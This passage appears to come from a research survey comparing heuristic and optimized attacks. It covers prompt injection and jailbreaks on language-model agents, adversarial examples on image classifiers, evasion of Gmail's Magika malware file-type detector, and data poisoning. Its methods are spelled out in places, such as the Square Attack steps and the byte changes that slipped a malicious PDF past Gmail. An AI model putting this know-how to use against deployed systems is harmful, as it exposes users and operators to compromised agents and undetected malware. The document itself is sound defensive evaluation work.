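On 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attack attempted, at least one contestant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. But this compares one run of the search with up to several hundred people. Only three individuals attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. So a single search run did about as well as a dedicated contestant, and the crowd's 100% is probably due largely to its size.

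### Why gradients do poorly on text

Nasr and colleagues argue that handmade attacks do about as well as optimized ones on language models because a small change of wording can shift a model's behavior unpredictably. They call current gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend the other three families of attack. Researchers had expected gradient attacks to work as well on text as on images, where algorithms that needed little compute broke defenses far more reliably than any person could. In its original settings, the gradient attack GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).

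In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) compared GCG with TAP on 80 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo. TAP is a relative of PAIR that explores several rewritings at once and drops the unpromising ones. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%. They attribute the gap to GCG's unstable optimization at reasonable computing budgets. This fits the earlier finding that GCG did not significantly outperform a greedy search without gradients.

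If a stock prompt ties with GCG because GCG optimizes poorly, the tie is no reason to stop worrying about strong attacks. Microsoft's red team and Nasr and colleagues agree that attackers don't need gradients to break a language model, but they draw nearly opposite lessons about testing because attacks without gradients vary widely. The crude attack in Nasr and colleagues' experiments was a fixed template, and it mostly failed. The gradient-free attacks that worked used a frontier model, a training run or a crowd of motivated people to adapt to the target over many attempts. TAP also had a strong model behind it when it beat GCG, with GPT-5 writing the attacks on a model with four billion parameters. Even the near tie on RPO, 98% against 96%, was between two optimized attacks.

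The search attack was expensive because the attacking model reasoned at length over every batch of candidates and because the system took work to build. It didn't use many queries. In the settings where it succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defense, so a service that allowed a hundred queries would often have been exposed. Nasr and colleagues don't give a total cost in dollars or hours.

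OpenAI has since tested whether adaptation adds anything beyond repeated attempts. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) had one language model attack another, either in independent attempts or in the same number of sequential attempts, where the attacker saw each response before trying again. The sequential attacker succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries.

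### Adaptive tests in 2026

The claim that human attackers outperform automated ones now looks dated. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, against a population of defending models, using about as much computation as some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human contestants had on scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest. An ordinary GPT-5.5, asked for a single attack with no practice attempts, roughly matched the contestants.

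Human attacks have also become much less effective against the best models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report from November, found that attacks people devised in that contest now succeed less than 1% of the time when replayed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues then had 16 cooperating agents attack each of 100 scenarios, with up to 320 queries in all. When Gemini 4 Argon ran the agents, they broke every model tested in at least a third of the scenarios. The tests favored the attacker because Google had switched off the protections outside the Gemini models and because the attacker's goal was a harmless but unrelated action, which a model has less reason to refuse than a theft.

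Other adaptive tests from 2026 found effects in the same direction but of very different sizes, so an adaptive attack can evidently still be fairly weak. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), one adaptive jailbreak method succeeded 98% of the time with no defense, 97.9% with Meta's filter Llama Guard 3 and 93.4% with a newer defense. Another adaptive method succeeded only 50% of the time with no defense, and the same two defenses reduced that to 39.9% and 35.2%. For prompt injection, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the highest success rate on Qwen3-4B, averaged over defenses, was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks there succeeded at most 50% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, the defenses that did best against fixed attacks, which is well below what Nasr and colleagues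 achieved on other models.

Defenses that work outside the model may be an exception to this record. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan an assistant's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because planted text can't change the plan and the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They add that such systems suit only a limited set of tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing defenses that control an assistant's actions from outside the model, but leaves open whether they withstand a strong adaptive attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker eventually broke every defense that relied on the model to protect itself, while program code that checked each response before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.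 But keeping a few known secrets out of a response is much easier than judging whether an action is harmful.

### Setting cost aside

Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignore the attacker's budget because they want to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. They hold that a defense can't count as robust if any single adaptive attack beats it. This rule gives no reason to prefer one breakable defense to another, even if one is harder to break.

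Two defenses that can both be broken may still differ greatly for an operator choosing between them. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) studied JBShield, a jailbreak detector whose designers had reported 0% attack success in some settings. They reached up to 53.4% success by adding the detector's own score to GCG's objective. They then built a replacement and attacked it with full knowledge of its design. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times the computation. Most operators would prefer the replacement, even though it can also be broken. However, the 7% comes from the replacement's own designers, and the history of image defenses is a reason to wait for someone else to attack it.

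Nasr and colleagues anticipate the objection that strong attacks take a lot of computation. They accept that a defense can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as encryption is. But breaking encryption takes more computation than current technology can deliver, and they don't think a defense that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours belongs in the same category. Athalye and colleagues made a similar point in 2018, writing that slowing an attack from one second to ten doesn't make a defense more robust.

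That is a good answer to a designer who claims that a defense is secure. It's less helpful to an operator whose options are all breakable, for whom it matters whether an attack that takes a day to compute can be reused. If it works on every user of a product, the cost per victim is close to nothing. If each target needs its own day of computing, many criminals will go elsewhere. Hofer and colleagues found that optimized attacks were only partly reusable. Injections optimized over a set of tasks also worked on unseen tasks, but those optimized on small open models didn't carry over to GPT-5. An evaluator can take the worst-case view and still report a defense's work factor beside the verdict.

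Kurakin and colleagues come close to doing this by reporting how often each model resisted attack at two query limits. Their strongest attacker could break Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model Kimi K3, but not equally easily. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 queries and 66% after the full budget, compared with 34% and 10% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 5% and 1% for Kimi K3.

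Their results also show how hard it is to know whether an attack was strong enough. When weaker Gemini models ran the attacking agents, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario for 150 queries. A tester with only those attackers would have reported a perfect defense. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defense, reports the same problem with an adaptive attack whose optimizer never received a signal it could learn from. The paper does not count the failed run as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

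Most designers can't easily get a stronger attacker, because researchers often withhold their code and attacking models for fear of misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found only one open, reproducible adaptive attack. It succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with the model's usual protections switched on.

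## Evasion: whether gradients find what random search misses

How much a defender loses by testing with a weak attacker depends on how hard the model's errors are to find. Weak attacks may match optimized ones because a classifier makes errors in so many places around any given image that an attacker can find one without gradients, which only speed up the search. This explanation is true under some limits on the attacker and badly wrong under others, and simple geometry shows where it stops being true. Researchers ran most of the relevant experiments between 2016 and 2020, on the image classifiers of that time.

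### How far a random change has to go

The simplest classifier multiplies each of the $d$ numbers in a picture $x$ by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and chooses between two labels by the sign of the total:

$$f(x) = w\cdot x + b$$

Suppose it labels $x$ correctly with margin $m = |f(x)|$, the distance of the score from zero. Adding a change $r$ to the picture shifts the score by $w\cdot r$. That shift is at most $\|w\|\,\|r\|$, the length of $w$ times the length of $r$, and it gets that large only if $r$ points along $w$. So the shortest change that brings the score to zero has length

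$$D = \frac{m}{\|w\|}.$$

The gradient of the score is simply $w$, so a white-box attacker knows the best direction exactly.

An attacker with no information picks a random direction $v$ of length 1 and moves along it, forward or backward. A move of length $t$ shifts the score by $t\,\|w\|\,c$, where $c$ is the part of $v$ that lies along $w$. The squares of the $d$ components of $v$ add up to 1 and no direction is special, so $c^2$ averages $1/d$ and $c$ is typically around $1/\sqrt{d}$. The attacker therefore has to travel about

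$$t \approx \frac{m\sqrt{d}}{\|w\|} = \sqrt{d}\,D.$$

A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 32 by 32 pixels in three colors, so $d$ is 3,072 and the random attacker needs a change about 55 times as large as the smallest one that works. For a 224-by-224 color picture, the factor is 388. The gap is similar when the change to each pixel is capped. If the weights are of similar size, moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in its best direction shifts the score about $\sqrt{d}$ times as far as moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in a random direction.

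Whether this matters depends on how much change the threat model allows. If the noise has length $R$, a single random try fools the classifier with probability

$$p = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{d}\,D}{R}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$. For CIFAR-10, noise 55 times as long as the shortest fooling change works on about 16% of tries, and noise 24 times as long works on about 1%. With 500 tries at the second length, an attacker who knows nothing about the model succeeds 99% of the time, which for most purposes is a tie with the gradient attack. At 10 times the shortest change the chance per try is about one in 70 million. No realistic number of tries makes up for that, while the gradient attack still succeeds with plenty of room to spare.

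Real networks aren't linear, but the rule still holds if the boundary between two labels is nearly flat close to the picture. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved this in *Robustness of classifiers*. They also analyzed an intermediate case, in which the attacker picks $k$ random directions and finds the best combination of them. The length needed then falls from $\sqrt{d}\,D$ to about $\sqrt{d/k}\,D$. With only 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a change ten times as long as the shortest one, which may still be hard to see on a large photograph. In tests on four networks, the measured lengths were on average within 10% of the prediction. Noise that is almost entirely random therefore becomes dangerous once the attacker can combine a modest number of directions well.

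### Errors under noise and errors nearby

The probability formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the distance to the nearest error from how often a model errs on noisy copies of a picture. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example for CIFAR-10. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each number puts a typical noisy copy at distance 5.54 from the original. If a linear classifier gets 1% of these copies wrong, its nearest error is at distance 0.23, more than 20 times closer.

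They then tested how well the linear formula describes neural networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network erred 1% of the time and used a gradient attack to look for the nearest error. Most pictures fell close to the line the formula predicts. In one example, a network trained on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) misread a panda as a miniature poodle in 0.1% of noisy copies, which were typically at a distance of 31.4 from the original. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is 0.246 away. The gradient attack found one at 0.189, and an error with a different wrong label at 0.024.

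A theorem from geometry supports part of this without any assumption about the model. Among all models with the same error rate under noise, the one with a flat boundary has errors farthest from the noisy copies of a picture, so any model that errs on noisy copies must have errors close to most of them. The theorem covers only distances from the noisy copies, so the evidence about the original picture comes from experiments.

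If Ford and colleagues are right, random and gradient attacks usually find the same region of errors, but the gradient attack enters it at a point much closer to the original input. This makes random noise a useful and easy check on a defense. They tested several published defenses that had only hidden the model's gradients from attackers, and none performed better under noise than an undefended model. Such a result is a warning rather than proof that a defense fails. One well-known model of handwritten digits withstood small optimized changes without improving under noise, and its boundary was far from flat.

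### How queries replace gradients

Blind noise is the weakest attack that doesn't use gradients. Many services return confidence scores with their labels, and an attacker can use these to tell whether a random change helped. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) presents an attack, SimBA, that does this in fewer than 20 lines of code. SimBA picks one color value of one pixel at random, raises it by a fixed step and checks the model's scores. If confidence in the correct label falls, SimBA keeps the change. Otherwise it tries lowering the value instead, and if that doesn't help either, it leaves the value unchanged. It then repeats this with a value it hasn't tried.

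The linear classifier shows why this works so well. Suppose all the weights have about the same size $a$, so that $\|w\| = a\sqrt{d}$. Each accepted step of size $s$ lowers the margin by $sa$, so $T$ steps remove the whole margin once $Tsa = m$. The steps are at right angles to one another, so the total change has length

$$s\sqrt{T} = \frac{m}{a\sqrt{T}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{T}}\;D.$$

The $\sqrt{d/k}$ rule applies here too, with the number of accepted steps in place of $k$. The attacker learns the sign of one entry in the gradient from each query. After testing 1% of the entries, the attacker needs a change ten times as long as the shortest one that works. Testing all of them would match the gradient attack.

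On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, SimBA fooled a standard network 98.6% of the time with an average of 1,665 queries. A version that adds smooth wave patterns instead of changing single pixels took 1,283 queries and succeeded 97.8% of the time. The best earlier attack that used scores needed 5,251 queries and succeeded 80.5% of the time. Attacks that used only the model's label needed 30,000 to 123,000 queries. Guo and colleagues also attacked Google's commercial image-labeling service and removed the top three labels from about 70% of 50 pictures within 5,000 queries each. At the time, 5,000 queries cost $7.50.

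Guo and colleagues didn't compare SimBA with a white-box attack, but other results allow a rough comparison. On CIFAR-10, SimBA succeeded every time, using about 320 queries and changes that averaged 2.04 in length. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, the standard limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 per pixel, which allows a total length of at most 1.74. An undefended model there has 0.0% accuracy under attacks that include gradient-based ones. So SimBA roughly matches those attacks on an undefended model, if we ignore its slightly longer changes and the few hundred queries it needs.

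The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It repeats the one-step gradient attack with smaller steps, and after each step it moves the picture back inside the permitted range:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x S(x_k,t)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ replaces any picture outside the permitted range with the nearest one inside it. PGD can get stuck, so testers often run it from several random starting points.

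Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, built a random search that stands up well beside PGD. It works as follows.

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each pushed up or down by the full permitted amount at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position and, for each color, push the whole square fully up or fully down.
3. Ask the model for its scores, and keep the square only if the correct label's lead over the runner-up has shrunk.
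4. Repeat with squares that get smaller over time, until the label changes or the queries run out.

Squares work well against image networks of that period because those networks scanned a picture with small square filters, and a solid square covers more complete filter positions than any other shape of the same area. On three undefended ImageNet networks, with a limit of 0.05 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, Square Attack failed on at most 0.3% of pictures and needed an average of 31 to 197 queries. For one of the networks the median was a single query, so the random stripes alone were enough for at least half the pictures. Scattering the changed pixels at random instead of grouping them into squares raised the average on another network from 73 queries to 339, but the attack still never failed. These results are about the best evidence there is for the view that attackers don't need to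 choose their changes carefully, but they come from undefended models under a fairly loose limit.

Random searches differ more in how often they succeed under tighter limits and against harder models. SimBA normally stops when the label changes, however long the perturbation has become. When Andriushchenko and colleagues capped that length, SimBA's wave-pattern version failed on 12.7% of pictures for one network and 35.5% for another, compared with 0.7% and 7.1% for Square Attack.

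They also compared Square Attack with PGD on defended models. The table shows how often each model still gave the right label after the attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. "Many restarts" means 10,000 in the first two rows and 100 in the others.

| Defended model | PGD, one run | PGD, many restarts | Square Attack, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
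| Digits, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% |
| Digits, adversarial training, limit on total length | 79.6% | 59.8% | 16.7% |

Logit pairing and squeezing are training methods that made the gradient misleading, and the digit model in the last row also misleads PGD. After one run of PGD, a tester would have thought several of these models fairly robust, but one run of random search showed otherwise. With enough restarts, PGD caught up with Square Attack on the first four models and beat it on three. These results are stronger evidence that these models hinder PGD than that random search is generally better.

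SimBA and Square Attack both numerically maximize a stated objective, so they are optimized attacks that don't use gradients. Their success shows that an attacker can replace gradients with queries, but not that optimization is unnecessary. Blind noise, which involves no optimization, needs a much looser limit on perturbation size to succeed.

### Rotations and shifts

A much cruder method than Square Attack can also beat gradients. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let the attacker rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its width and height. Such a change has only three parameters, the angle and the two shifts. One attacker tried all 775 combinations on a grid. A second tried ten random combinations and kept the most damaging. The third started from a random combination and took 200 gradient steps.

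| Undefended model | No attack | One random change | 200 gradient steps | Worst of 10 random | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.3% | 94.2% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

On both sets of photographs, 200 gradient steps did about as much damage as a single random rotation and shift. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, 200 steps take about as much compute as 600 forward passes. That is 60 times the compute of ten random tries and not far below the 775 passes for the full grid, so a lack of compute doesn't explain the result.

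Engstrom and colleagues explain the result by plotting the model's loss, a measure of how wrong it is, against the angle and the shift. The plots have many separate peaks, most of them low, and a gradient attack climbs the nearest one and stops there. Earlier work had found that when the attacker can change thousands of pixels separately, the peaks are all roughly similar in height, so it hardly matters which one the attack climbs. With only three numbers to adjust, an attack has few ways around a low peak, but it can try every combination on a grid. An equally fine grid over 3,072 pixel values would have far too many points to check.

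*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that grid search finds more of these errors than gradient-based search does. Its much finer grid of 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly further, so the coarse grid had missed few of them.

A defender who relied on gradients here could badly overestimate a model's robustness. Engstrom and colleagues trained an ImageNet model on randomly rotated and shifted pictures. It scored 66.0% on ordinary pictures, 66.1% under the gradient attack, and 32.9% under the grid attack. The crude attack also led to a better defense. Training on the worst of ten random changes raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the grid attack to about 70%, compared with about 60% for training on random changes.

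### What adversarial training does to random attacks

Adversarial training, the one family of image defenses with a good record against adaptive attacks, attacks the model while it learns. At each step, PGD looks for the permitted change that hurts the current model most, and training then adjusts the model's parameters to classify the changed pictures correctly. In symbols, with parameters $\theta$, loss $L$ and correct label $y$, it looks for

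$$\min_{\theta}\;\operatorname*{average}_{(x,y)}\;\max_{|r_i|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+r,\,y).$$

The inner maximum covers every change $r$ that moves no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$.

RobustBench tracks how well this works. Its main test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks, including Square Attack. A 2018 CIFAR-10 model that helped establish the method classifies 87.14% of ordinary pictures correctly and 44.04% under AutoAttack. The top model as of April 2026, a very large network trained with 300 million additional synthetic pictures, scored 93.68% and 73.71%. Progress may be approaching a limit, since *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites evidence that accuracy under such attacks levels off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked pictures also fool people.

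AutoAttack lowers the top model's accuracy by 20 percentage points. Random noise under the same limit would probably find very few of those errors. RobustBench doesn't test random noise, but the linear calculation gives a rough idea of its effect. Even the best of a thousand random tries would shift the score only about 6% as far as the best permitted change, so noise should succeed only on pictures that the model was already close to getting wrong. A defender who tested only with noise would report an accuracy close to 93.68%.

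Adversarial training somewhat reduces the advantage of gradients over random noise, but the advantage remains large under a perturbation limit of 8/255. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training also reduced errors under noise. Of the models they compared, the adversarially trained one departed furthest from the linear prediction, and its nearest errors were farther away than its performance under noise implied.

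Testers still use random search because gradients are sometimes misleading. On the digit model from the 2018 work, Square Attack left 88.25% accuracy, almost the same as the 88.13% left by the strongest white-box attack. But it took up to 50 runs of 20,000 queries per picture, which few online services would allow. On another defended digit model, Square Attack left 92.58% accuracy, compared with 93.33% for the best white-box attack. One CIFAR-10 defense on RobustBench kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, but 30 more runs of Square Attack and one run of a gradient method lowered that to 7.4%. Changing the gradient method can also lower a model's measured accuracy. One model's score fell from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10% when testers adapted the gradient to a component that the model's designers had added.

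The defense lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, so whether it is worth using depends on how the attacker behaves. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with undefended networks of the same or a similar design. The robust models averaged 87.49% on ordinary pictures, 7.59 points below the undefended networks, and 53.44% under AutoAttack. If the undefended model scores 0% under attack, the earlier break-even formula implies that the defense reduces total errors only when more than about 12% of inputs are attacks. This threshold assumes that the attackers optimize. If they only add random noise within 8/255, an ordinary model already handles most of it, so the defense loses the 7.59 points for almost no benefit.

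The protection is also specific to the kind of change used in training, so an attacker can use rotations against a model trained on pixel changes without needing gradients. In the rotation experiments, CIFAR-10 models trained against pixel changes scored 6.0% under the grid attack, barely better than the 2.8% of undefended models. On digits, the trained model scored 1.2%, worse than the undefended model's 26.0%.

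### Malware in Gmail attachments

A more recent test targeted part of Gmail's malware scanning, which real attackers have reason to evade. Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify the file type of each attachment, then sends the file to a scanner that specializes in that type. An attacker who makes Magika mistake a malicious PDF for another type of file can get it past the PDF scanner. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), whose study modeled the attacker who "doesn't compute gradients", worked with Google to attack this system. Google had published Magika, and Gmail ran the same parameters as the public version at the time, so this was a true white-box attack on a production system. Surveys of industry suggest that such attacks are rare.

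Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. The attack is a version of GCG that replaces bytes instead of words. Changing five bytes misled Magika on 90% of files. When the attack was restricted to bytes that can change without breaking the file, reaching 90% took 13 bytes, and with more bytes it succeeded on every file type tested. The researchers also sent a known malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account. Besides fooling the model, they had to remove the file's extension and get past older checks.

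How much an attacker loses by choosing changes at random depends on how many candidates they can test. There are 1,536 positions and 255 other values for each, so there are 391,680 ways to change a single byte. The gradient attack improved as it tested more candidates per step, but the gains shrank beyond about 8,000, or 2% of the total. A random attacker who tests the same number gets an arbitrary 2% instead of the most promising 2%, and would presumably need more steps or more bytes. But anyone who has downloaded the model can run it as often as they like, so the lack of gradients slows this attacker without stopping them.

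Adversarial training as a defense lowered Magika's accuracy on normal files from 99% to 97% when it covered changes of 10 bytes, and to below 90% when it covered 15. An attacker who changed more bytes than the training covered still succeeded nearly every time.

A secret key was a better defense. The private model that Gmail now uses scrambles its input with that key and one round of a standard encryption method. An attacker who trained 512 substitute models with other keys, and optimized against all of them together, had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. But an attacker with no substitute models can still make the defended model fail by changing a large number of bytes at random.

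This matters because malware authors have little reason to change only a few bytes. An altered picture must still look the same to a person, but nobody reads the comments inside a PDF. The researchers acknowledge that changing 100 bytes is no more obvious than changing 10, and that most common formats have room for more than 1,000 free bytes near the start of the file. Gradients help most when the attacker can change only a few bytes, and these formats don't impose that limit.

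## Poisoning: whether the design of the poison matters

A poisoner can't see whether an attack works until somebody trains a model on the poisoned data. This slows trial and error, which should make careful design matter more, but it also makes a good design hard to compute. Heuristic attacks have matched optimized ones on simple models but usually not on deep networks, at least when the attacker controls a small share of the data and wants to lower the model's overall accuracy. Attackers with other goals, such as planting a hidden behavior or corrupting a single concept, face different limits.

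### A training problem inside the attack problem

Suppose a defender trains a model with parameters $w$ on clean data $D_{tr}$ together with the attacker's poison $D_p$. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss $L$:

$$w^*(D_p) = \arg\min_w\; L(D_{tr}\cup D_p,\; w).$$

The attacker wants the finished model to do badly on other clean data, $D_v$:

$$\max_{D_p}\; L\big(D_v,\; w^*(D_p)\big).$$

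This is a two-level (or bilevel) problem, because every candidate poison in the second line requires a complete solution of the first. The poison doesn't appear directly in the attacker's objective and affects it only through the trained parameters. By the chain rule, its gradient is therefore a product of two factors:

$$\frac{\partial L(D_v,w^*)}{\partial D_p} = \frac{\partial L(D_v,w^*)}{\partial w^*}\cdot\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial D_p}.$$

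One backward pass gives the first factor. The second is how far the parameters would move if the poison changed slightly and the defender trained the model again. For simple models there is a formula for it. At the end of training, the gradient of the training loss is zero, and it has to remain zero after the poison changes. Writing $f$ for the training loss, this gives

$$\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial D_p} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w\,\partial w}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w\,\partial D_p}.$$

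The matrix in parentheses has one entry for every pair of parameters, and the time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. A classifier with one weight per pixel of a small digit image has under a thousand parameters, so inverting its matrix is easy. ResNet-18, a standard image network, has about 11 million, and its matrix would have more than 100 trillion entries.

Attackers therefore use approximations. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) describes several. One method differentiates through only a few steps of training. Another freezes the model and looks for poison whose gradient resembles a harmful update. A third gives attacker and defender the same objective, so the attacker looks for examples that are hard to fit. But such examples don't necessarily harm the model's performance on other data. When Lu and colleagues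 tried the third method on two neural networks, accuracy rose slightly.

Their attack, TGDA, estimates the product it needs without building the large matrix, and alternates its updates with the model's training steps. It also trains a small network that converts clean images into poisoned ones, so it can produce thousands at once, whereas most older methods made them one at a time.

Even the exact formula describes only small changes around one outcome of training, and a neural network has many possible outcomes. An "optimized" poison is therefore the best that a particular solver found. It may be far from the best possible, so a poison made with a simple heuristic could match it.

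### Mislabeled points where a class is densest

Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, asked whether an attacker needs two-level optimization at all when the target is a linear classifier. Their attack, BetaPoisoning, ignores the classifier. It finds the place where examples of one class are most concentrated, puts a new example there and gives it the label of another class. To measure concentration at a point $x_p$, it uses

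$$P(x_p\mid y_t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_p-x_i\|^2}{h}\right),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the attacker's own examples of the target class $y_t$, and $h$ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. The attack builds each poisoned example as a weighted mixture of a few real ones and adjusts only the weights. Mixing 15 real examples was enough for handwritten digits and 30 for photographs, so the attack had 15 or 30 numbers to adjust instead of 784 or 3,072.

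BetaPoisoning counts as a heuristic attack here, even though it maximizes a quantity, because that quantity describes the data and not the target model. The attack needs neither the model's parameters nor its training set.

The attack works because a linear classifier has a single flat boundary, which can't enclose a cluster of wrong labels in the middle of a class. To fit those labels, the classifier has to move the whole boundary. In a two-dimensional example that Cinà and colleagues plot, though, the two-level objective favors points far from the densest part of the class.

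Cinà and colleagues compared BetaPoisoning with two-level attacks that had full knowledge of the model. They attacked two linear classifiers, support vector machines and logistic regression, each trained to separate two kinds of digit or two kinds of photograph. Accuracy fell steadily under both kinds of attack as the share of poison rose. They present the accuracies as curves and describe the attacks as comparable, with BetaPoisoning sometimes ahead when the classifier was only weakly regularized (regularization is a penalty that keeps a model simple). The running times differed greatly when poison made up 20% of the training set.

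| Target | BetaPoisoning | Two-level attack |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, digits | 11 seconds | 2 to 3 minutes |
| Logistic regression, digits | 11 seconds | 4 to 8 minutes |
| Support vector machine, photographs | 6 to 7 seconds | 40 seconds to 2 minutes |
| Logistic regression, photographs | 7 to 9 seconds | 1.8 to 4.9 hours |

An exact solution of the two-level problem would produce at least as much loss on the validation set as BetaPoisoning does. The solver maximizes this loss in place of the attacker's real goal. So where BetaPoisoning worked better, either the solver had missed better poison or validation loss was a poor guide to accuracy on new examples.

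This is a real tie, but the conditions favored the attacker, who added 75 or 100 examples to training sets of 300 or 400 clean ones. An attacker who can supply a fifth of the data doesn't need each example to be highly effective. Small training sets also make poisoning look easier than it is. When Lu and colleagues enlarged the training set while keeping the poison at 3%, two older optimized attacks became less effective.

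### Label flipping against deep networks

Lu and colleagues then ran attacks on all ten classes of the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets, adding poison equal to 3% of the training set. The fastest attack, label flipping, takes real examples and changes their labels by a fixed rule. It requires no optimization, so they count its running time as zero. The table shows how many percentage points each attack lowered the model's accuracy, with the attack's running time in parentheses.

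| Data and model | Accuracy without poison | Label flipping | Best earlier optimized attack tested | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 (19 hours) | 2.79 (1.1 hours) |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 (239 hours) | 1.50 (15 hours) |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 (2,153 hours) | 1.11 (75 hours) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 | 1.13 (35 hours) | 4.29 (42 hours) |
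| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 2.05 (108 hours) | 5.54 (162 hours) |

On logistic regression, label flipping required no computation and did more than half as much damage as the best optimized attacks. On ResNet-18, it did about 3% as much damage as optimized attacks. TGDA, an optimized attack, roughly doubled that network's error rate, from 5.1% to 10.6%, while label flipping raised it to only 5.2%.

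Deep networks can probably tolerate flipped labels because their boundaries are flexible. A network can memorize a mislabeled example and still classify similar examples correctly, which a flat boundary doesn't allow. Lu and colleagues also tried adding one flipped example for every clean one, and the two MNIST networks lost only 0.1 and 0.07 points.

The earlier optimized attacks also did very little to these networks. One of them ran for 2,153 hours (about 90 days) and lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.09 points. Its optimizer was weak, and a better one appeared in 2022. A researcher who had only the earlier attack to compare with label flipping might have reported a tie and wrongly concluded that optimization doesn't help.

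TGDA assumes that the attacker knows the training data, the model's design and the training procedure. Poison computed for logistic regression lowered the two MNIST networks' accuracy by just 0.12 and 0.27 points, though poison computed for the convolutional network transferred well. Attacking ResNet-18 required splitting the work among eight GPUs. Lu and colleagues would like 3% poison to lower accuracy by far more than 3 points, and TGDA is well short of that. But TGDA has an advantage that the accuracy figures don't measure. A person checking labels would probably find nothing wrong, because the attack leaves them correct and, against neural networks, the altered images look much like the originals.

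Flipped labels might also do so little because attackers usually choose them blindly. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, tested this by giving two attackers the same power, to flip a limited number of labels, and letting only one of them use gradients. At every training step, this attacker sees the current model and the gradient that honest data would produce. For logistic regression with several classes, flipping the label of an example $x$ from $y$ to $c$ turns the combined gradient away from the honest one in proportion to

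$$\Gamma = \langle \Delta_c, x\rangle - \langle \Delta_y, x\rangle,$$

where $\Delta_c$ is the part of the honest gradient that belongs to class $c$. The contributions of different examples simply add up, so the attacker does as much harm as possible in that step by making the flips with the largest positive $\Gamma$.

The chosen flips generally lowered accuracy more than random ones on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, including on a two-layer network for which the formula isn't exact. So the choice of flips matters even when the attacker can only flip labels. However, this attacker can read the whole model throughout training and choose new flips at every step, which is far more than someone can do by mislabeling a batch of pictures once and uploading it.

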